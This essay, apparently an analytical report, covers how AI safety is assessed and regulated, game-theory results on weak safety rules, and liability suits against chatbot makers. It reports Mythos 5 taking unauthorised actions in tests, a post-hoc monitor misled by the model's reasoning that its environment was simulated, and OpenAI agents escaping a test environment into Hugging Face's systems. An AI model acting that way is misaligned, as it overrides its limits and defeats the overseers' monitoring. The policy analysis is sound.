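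Fixing the connection wouldn't be enough in general, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Many useful products also need internet access.

The investigation also found a real example of a shared failure, in which the same mistaken claim affected both a model and its monitor. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor that reviews a model's work afterwards, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and this misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The safeguard was therefore weakest when Anthropic needed it. Testing the monitor on other models' transcripts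 might not have revealed this. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, it flagged about half of the actions during the attack even with the reasoning included.

The developer's decisions are part of the explanation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released it after tests showed only a small loss in alignment. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 worse. Testing the weights could reveal the behaviour, but not the company's decision to accept some loss of alignment for a more usable model.

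The incidents are evidence about a system made up of certain models, a faulty test environment and instructions that set no limits on where to search, with no live monitoring. They do not amount to a rating of Claude as customers use it. Anthropic found that the filters on its released products would have blocked the three main incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

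### The price of testing everything together

Rating whole systems would avoid many of these errors, but there are far too many systems to rate them all. Litvak's phishing benchmark used 220,000 evaluations to cover 11 models and 10 kinds of prompt, an average of 2,000 per combination. Adding 5 filter settings and 10 hosts would raise the number of combinations from 110 to 5,500 and require 11 million evaluations at the same rate. Those evaluations would still leave out the people who use the system.

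Systems that include people are harder to test because the events that matter most are often rare. Suppose a school gets five self-harm alerts in a year and staff respond properly to all of them. If staff had a 45% chance of mishandling any given alert, they would still have about a 5% chance of getting all five right, so a perfect year is weak evidence. Combining results from many schools would give stronger evidence, but only if the schools handle alerts in much the same way. Simulated emergencies also help, although staff may respond faster when they suspect a drill.

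Systems also change faster than anyone can reassess them. McDermid and colleagues write that safety engineers have traditionally focused on the decision to deploy and scrutinized later updates less. That works for a product whose design changes little over the years, but a tutoring app can get a new model, prompt and host within a few months, and the firm may not hear about all of the changes.

A result for one system may be weak evidence about the next. Car engineers have tried to avoid this problem by analysing a part as a "safety element out of context", before they know exactly where it will go. One of the York researchers advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the back axle. Covering all the possible arrangements turned out to be more complicated than analysing one actual car, and a general language model has far more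 possible uses than a motor.

It is also unclear who would do the work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that no single actor can ensure that AI agents are safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The tutoring firm can't inspect how a closed model was trained, and the model's developer probably doesn't know that the school uses it.

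Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people treat safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were. Companies could settle whether a model was safe before releasing it, and everyone would know whom to blame if it wasn't. That convenience doesn't make the belief true, but testing models is still worthwhile because it saves money, since one test of a popular model can inform thousands of apps. Such a test would be more useful if its report listed the conditions it assumed, such as which filters were on, which tools the model had and how long the conversations lasted. The tutoring firm could then spend its limited budget on the ways its app departs from those conditions, and on hazards that exist only in the finished system, such as a filter that blocks a pupil's call for help.

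## How laws choose between companies, models and uses

The tutoring firm may look for hazards because it wants a good product, but a law could also require the firm, the school or the developer of the original model to look for them. Entity-based regulation applies to certain kinds of companies, model-based regulation to certain kinds of models, and use-based regulation to what people do with a model. Most actual laws combine these approaches.

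### Trigger, duty and assessment

Every such law specifies what brings someone under it, who has to act, and what they have to assess or disclose. Lawmakers can pick a different unit (company, model or use) for each of these.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, combines a model-based trigger with a largely entity-based set of duties. It applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a very large model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so the trigger is a fact about a set of weights. The duties fall on the developer, and much of what it has to publish concerns the company. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes an enterprise-wide framework that explains how the developer handles catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and governs its own use of its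 models.

The Institute for Law & AI's primer *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the harm, and the actor best placed to prevent it, as precisely as they can. It goes through the candidates from chip makers to end users. The advice is sensible, but the best-placed actor can differ from one harm to the next, even for a single product. When a school uses an AI product, for example, only the developer can stop its staff from stealing the weights, but only the school can make sure that somebody opens an alert about self-harm.

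### Five laws compared

The table separates the EU's rules for models from its rules for uses, because they have different triggers. The large numbers are counts of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as its training compute.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | What they assess or disclose | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The model's provider | The model and its documentation, plus risks, incidents and security for the largest models | Duties for new models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
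| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Supplying or using a system for a listed purpose, such as evaluating pupils | The system's provider and the organisation that uses it | The system in its intended use | In stages, after the rules for models |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | A company-wide framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents | Since January 1, 2026 |
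| New York RAISE Act | The same size of model, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | A similar framework, and incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large developer of frontier models | The developer, which must hire an independent auditor | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
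| China's generative AI measures | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | The service's provider | A security assessment and a filing about the algorithm | Since August 2023 |

The American laws have converged. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, but the final version dates from an amendment of March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York originally planned to cover models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Andrews's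 *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports the $500 million threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The table shows that who has legal duties for the tutoring app depends heavily on where the school is. The three American laws apply to the developer of the original model, not to the host, the tutoring firm or the school. In the EU, the tutoring firm would probably have duties, as would the school as the organisation using the system, because the AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes to steer a pupil's learning as a high-risk use. Fine-tuning could also make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training compute,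 which is far more than fine-tuning on tutoring transcripts would need.

China's system comes closest to officially transferring a rating from a model to the apps built on it. An app that directly calls a model already on the government's register can go through a simpler local registration, and it must display the model's name and filing number. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it relies on the model's assessment remaining informative after the app adds its own instructions and tools, which is often doubtful.

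### The case for covering large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-developed argument for regulating companies rather than models or uses. It proposes a law that would apply to any developer that spends a lot on advanced AI, and its sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion a year on research and development. The law would cover only the new, large-scale risks of the most advanced systems and leave ordinary uses, such as processing insurance claims, to other laws.

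Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is about the weaknesses of compute thresholds. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by reasoning for longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. A count of training operations leaves out this extra reasoning because it happens after training, even though it can raise a model's scores substantially, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

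It is also hard to define which operations count toward a threshold. A developer might use one model to write training examples for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the operations used to write them. They would also have to decide whether to include operations from a training run that failed and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Two states could adopt identical thresholds and still disagree about which models exceed them, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept their models just below the threshold.

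A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, including many that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but training compute would still be a poor guide to danger if most progress came from something other than more compute.

Lawmakers could instead base coverage on dangerous behaviour, for example by applying the law to any model that deceives its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure such behaviour, and that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for it. These objections are fair, but only against using behaviour to decide whom the law covers, since a company already covered for other reasons can still be required to test for deception.

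They next argue that danger can come from several models together. A developer might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each under the threshold. Or it might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Testing either one alone could reveal little danger. This is the atomistic fallacy again, and a law that covers one model at a time would build it into the assessment.

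Some risks lie outside any model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and build its own models with it. An employee could sabotage the company's security, or its executives could quietly abolish an internal check on their decisions. None of these events would change how an existing model behaves, so mandatory model testing would not uncover them.

A law that covers the company also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. A developer can fine-tune an old model, combine it with others or change its scaffold, and a law that required a report on each "new" model would need a rule for every such case. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the developer could instead report at regular intervals on what it has found in all its models and systems, and report major decisions in between. One model name often covers several versions, so this is one of the most practical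 arguments for their approach.

One argument for regulating AI developers compares them with banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make the drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. New York seems to have reasoned similarly. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the state put a new office inside its Department of Financial Services in charge of the RAISE Act.

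### What a company rule misses

Probably the easiest objection to answer is that a company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and only a few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. SB 53's definition of "affiliate", reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any person under common control with the developer, even through intermediaries.

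Small developers are a harder problem. If methods improve enough for a firm with a modest budget to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will not cover that firm. California's revenue test could also miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. If that laboratory trained a large enough model, it would still have SB 53's basic duties, but not the ones for large developers.

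Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure than in strict limits on who may possess a model, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules even if models behind the frontier were dangerous. That is a fair defence of an entity-based law, but it means accepting that such a law might not cover the models most likely to cause a particular disaster.

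Open weights also weaken the comparison with banks. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can monitor its users and add a filter, much as a bank can change its procedures. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run and alter copies outside its control. A rule that applies to the company can govern the decision to publish and the tests beforehand, but it can't make the developer supervise copies it doesn't know about.

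New York has acknowledged part of this problem. When someone unconnected to the developer has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to the developer, but others may not have the missing information either.

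Some harms arise only in use. When the tutoring app's filter blocks a pupil's call for help, the original developer may have done everything properly. A rule for educational software, unlike one for large developers, could require the tutoring firm to test for this.

Use-based rules can be very burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed this paperwork to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. This is a good objection to the bill's wording, but a weaker one to a short list of uses, such as marking exams, where mistakes have obvious victims.

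General-purpose models also make older rules harder to apply. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers designed many of their tools for single-task systems, so the tools rely on assumptions about such systems. An impact assessment is much easier to write for software that ranks loan applications than for a chatbot that might be used for almost any task.

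Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball and Ramakrishnan. He thinks regulating how people apply AI within a country is broadly feasible, and notes that governments already do it, but he argues that rules for developing ever more capable systems face structural limits because the competition is global. The two positions can be combined. A government might find rules for school software easier to enforce than rules for frontier research, but the school software rules wouldn't help prevent the theft of a frontier model.

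### How a rule for app makers can backfire

Another reason not to regulate only the firms that build products is that a weak safety rule for those firms can make products less safe than no rule at all, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show using game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

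The simplest version has one developer and one app firm, and safety is a single number. The developer moves first and brings the technology to safety level β₀. The app firm then raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. A safer product earns more money, and the developer gets a share δ of the revenue. Each firm pays for its own improvement, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement, so doubling it costs four times as much. With the other constants set to 1, the profits are:

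developer's profit = δβ₁ − β₀²

app firm's profit = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the developer and the app firm split the revenue equally. Without any rule, the app firm adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer provides, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns about 0.19.

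Now a regulator requires the app firm to reach 0.40, which is below the product's current safety level. The developer can then stop investing, leaving the app firm to raise safety from 0 to 0.40 alone. That costs the app firm 0.16 and brings in 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also gets 0.20, at no cost, which is more than the 0.19 it earned before. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

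These are the outcomes under several other rules:

| Rule | Safety after developer | Safety of product | Developer's profit | App firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| App firm must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| App firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| App firm must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
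| Developer must reach 0.50 and app firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a floor for the app firm backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, so it carries on as before. Above it, the floor makes the product safer than it would have been without the rule. The harmful range is narrower when the developer gets less of the revenue, and with a 20% share it runs from 0.45 to 0.50.

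A strict rule for the app firm alone brings the product's safety to 1.00, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the app firm from giving up, and takes all the profit. Setting a minimum for both firms gives the same safety and leaves each of them better off than with no rule. Without the rule, neither firm could trust the other to deliver that outcome, because each would earn more by cutting back when its turn came. Laufer and colleagues describe the regulation as a commitment device because it makes each firm's promise enforceable.

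Laufer and colleagues prove a more general result for the fuller version, in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. Some rule will backfire whenever costs have this squared form and would lead both firms to invest in both qualities without regulation. In the cases the researchers simulated, the problem remained even when the firms could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning of the rule. But they prove only that some floor just below the unregulated level will backfire, and the loss from such a floor could be tiny.

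Laufer and colleagues make several assumptions that matter for real laws. They assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor, and that the app firm can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A tutoring firm could add a filter, but it would struggle to fix a model that lies about its work. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the app firm never makes the technology less safe. Real fine-tuning often does, which they mention but leave for later research.

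A developer with many customers would also have less reason to cut back on safety than the example suggests. If only school apps had to meet a minimum safety standard, a developer that neglected safety would lose revenue from all its other products. The risk of cutbacks is greater when similar rules cover most of the market.

Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the paper's model doesn't measure any existing law. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both model providers and application builders, so it isn't the arrangement the paper warns about most. England's standards for school products are closer to it, because they put responsibility on the supplier that deals with the school. A supplier with enough bargaining power could pass those demands on to the model's developer by contract, but a small tutoring firm probably can't dictate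 terms to a frontier developer.

### Two government actions against Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic itself a supply-chain risk, while the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models.

The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that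 a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whether or not the "supply-chain risk" designation was justified, applying it to the company fits the government's stated reason. The government was concerned about what the company might do with its control over its models, and no test score for Claude could settle that. The designation is therefore almost no help in judging whether Claude gives pupils bad advice, and a school would be seriously mistaken to read it as a safety rating.

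The Commerce Department's order of June 12 had a narrower target. It told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic had released both models that week. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026), but the order gave no specific details of the concern (Reuters, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026).

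The order named models and restricted users, but if the reports are right, the weakness was in the safeguards, which belong to the deployment. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everybody, including users the order didn't cover. It called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

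An order about named models is easier to end than a judgement about a company, because the developer can fix or replace the model. It also doesn't affect the company's other products. But such an order works only while somebody controls access to the model. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, so no such order could be effective against that model.

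### When the model is not yet on the market

The EU's first big enforcement case may depend on whether a model that has escaped from a test counts as a product. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Anthropic's models had also entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. So although a model triggers the Act, many of the questions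 are about the developer. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, and that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. A simulated exercise that reached the internet by accident fits this definition poorly, even though the agents reached real companies.

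The Commission has a better argument about models that are already on sale. Article 55 requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Anthropic's incidents involved both Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could use, and an internal research model. The Act could therefore cover the same conduct by one model but not the other, even though a hacked company would suffer the same harm from either.

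China's measures have a similar gap, because they don't cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. California's SB 53 applies earlier, when a developer trains a model. Large developers must describe how they govern internal use and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find there. But the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If an agent broke into another company's computers during a test and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to file an incident report, even though the law covers that developer.

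## Who is liable when a model becomes part of a product

A regulator can fine a company after an accident, but an injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue. When a model is part of another company's product, there may be several companies to sue, and a court may have to decide a different legal question about each one.

### A defective product or a careless company

Suppose a pupil asks the tutoring app about dieting, follows its dangerous advice and ends up in hospital. The family could bring a product liability claim, arguing that the app was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Product liability is usually strict, so the family wouldn't have to show that anybody was careless. Or they could claim negligence, arguing that a company or person owed the pupil a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care. Either way, they would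 also have to show that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than on the firm's conduct, which is the test for negligence, so a firm can lose on one claim and win on the other. For example, a firm that tests its app for months may still sell it with a dangerous fault, and can then be liable without having been careless.

The two claims also require different evidence. To prove a defect, the family would want the exact configuration the pupil used and tests of how it answers such questions. To prove negligence, they would want emails, test records and the firm's reasons for releasing the app when it did. Common Sense Media's rating of an app is closer to the first kind of evidence, and the Future of Life Institute's company grades are closer to the second. The distinction is slightly less clear in American law, because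 courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was practical.

Lawyers commonly plead both strict product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has two strict liability counts, for defective design and failure to warn, and repeats both as negligence counts. The negligence counts can survive even if a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

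### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Only natural persons can claim, so a school could not use it to recover its own losses. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots.

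Directives take effect through national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for passing those laws. In a country that misses the deadline, a family suing a private company would generally have to rely on the older national rules.

Anyone who develops a product, or puts their own name on one that somebody else made, is its manufacturer under the definition DataGuidance quotes. The tutoring firm is therefore the manufacturer of its app, even though most of the engineering went into another company's model. A school that built a tutor for its own use would also fit the definition.

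The model's developer can also be liable, because a component is itself a product, according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*. If a defective model made the app defective, the family could claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies would divide the cost between themselves. This helps the family when the app firm is too small to pay. But the developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished app or from the app firm's instructions.

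Fine-tuning brings in another rule. Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it does two things:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
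- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Training a general model on tutoring transcripts might or might not count as a substantial modification. A developer that invites customers to fine-tune its model has presumably foreseen some of the results. But this test doesn't depend on the amount of computing, so fine-tuning too small to matter under the AI Act's guidelines could still qualify. The tutoring firm is a manufacturer in any case, so a finding of substantial modification would mainly strengthen the developer's defence.

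DataGuidance explains that a substantial modification made through a software update, or through an AI system's continued learning, counts as a new release. An app that went on sale in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update. Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose after release, but not if it was caused by an update, or the lack of one, that was within their control. A developer that changed the model behind its API without telling customers would struggle to use this defence.

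There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It might cover a completely new kind of jailbreak, but it would be hard to use for refusals weakened by fine-tuning, because researchers have described that problem repeatedly.

Outsiders often can't find out which version of a model produced an answer. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence and requiring them to presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, provided the claimant has shown that this is likely.

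Two limits in the directive could matter for language models. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model may not be liable, while a firm that sells an app containing that model still can be. The directive's introductory text also excludes information from the meaning of "product". A company might argue that bad dieting advice is information, and the family would reply that the software that produced it is defective.

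### The app, the words and the supplier

American courts face the same problem without a statute written for it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that these courts have typically viewed software as a service, which leaves unsettled whether strict liability applies to language models.

The most informative ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A teenager, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, including one playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling decided only which claims she could try to prove.

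The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters designed with human mannerisms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the ruling as treating the company's large language model as a product, but the judge's wording was narrower and concerned the app. The difference matters to a developer that sells only the model, because its customers' age checks are not part of what it sells.

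The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection for a chatbot's human mannerisms, which exist mostly in the words it produces, but a weaker one for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations.

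The part of the ruling about Google is the most relevant to the tutoring app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be held liable for a finished product in two cases. In the first, the component itself is defective and causes the harm. In the second, the maker takes a substantial part in building the component into the product, doing so makes the product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

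Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had already made public. But the mother alleged that Google had invented and first built the model, and had provided intellectual property and computing services without which the product would not have existed. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company's work designing seats with a carmaker did not count as substantial participation.

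Goldman worries that the reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for harm from any app built on its model, and that developers would respond by not letting others use their models. The judge relied on an unusually close relationship, so Goldman probably overstates the risk for a developer that sells ordinary API access. Such a developer still faces some risk, because a supplier of a defective component can be liable without a close relationship.

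The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. According to the complaint, Google employees had researched the dangers of its models and reported on them. So an internal safety assessment that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers would count in a company's favour could also help a claimant show that the company knew about a danger.

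Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle the suits over under-age users, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, so no court will now decide whether those allegations were true.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so who supplied what is mostly not at issue in the cases against it. Courts still have to decide whether there is legally a product and, if so, what it is.

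Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* summarises an early case. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions, and that OpenAI had safety features it didn't use. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court brought together twelve such cases under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". That name doesn't mean the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put challenges to the complaints on hold, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings.

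The claimants allege defects that include sycophantic design, missing safety features and rushed testing, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Rushed testing is a complaint about OpenAI's conduct. It may explain how a defect got into ChatGPT, but the same behaviour would be just as defective in a product tested for a year.

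AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* recounts OpenAI's claim, made in its defence in the Raine case, that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times. This evidence of the product's behaviour is more relevant than a benchmark score because it comes from the actual conversations. But a safeguard can work 100 times and fail when the user is most at risk, so a jury would also have to consider ChatGPT's other replies.

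In Florida suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

OpenAI could still be found negligent even if it won the argument about products. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the judge held that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a jury in one of those cases found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

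In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints also cite whistleblowers, insufficient testing before releases and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Much of this evidence is about the developer and overlaps with what the company raters collect.

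| Case | Position | What the claim or ruling judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims survived in 2025, then a settlement | The app's design features, and Google as the possible maker of a component |
| California social media cases | Negligence verdict in one case in March 2026 | The companies' conduct, since the judge held that the platforms were not products |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Pending | ChatGPT and its design, according to the families; a service, according to OpenAI |
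| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A federal judge refused to pause it in April 2026 | The design of ChatGPT and OpenAI's warnings, with no ruling on whether it is a product |
| Florida State University suits | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether OpenAI had a duty to warn |
| State attorneys general | Pending | OpenAI's claims about safety, and its handling of children's data |

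The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that *Lyons* is separate from a state case because it concerns a man's suicide, while the state case concerns his killing of his mother. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported on December 1 that families were still fighting their cases in San Francisco. No ruling in these cases has treated model weights alone, apart from any app, as the product.

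### Proposals for a federal rule

Congress could settle some of this nationally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products. More recently, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, including attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

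Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating large developers as companies, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government commission license private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. The certificate would protect it from lawsuits for damages by people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models.

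Ball compares developers to a phone company, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster made calls. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a phone company can't design its lines to block fraudulent calls, while a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can review an account's past requests.

A developer would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, or from loss of control, such as when a model escapes from a secure test and defrauds strangers. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems would seem to fall under the loss-of-control exception. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could reduce or remove the protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in damage.

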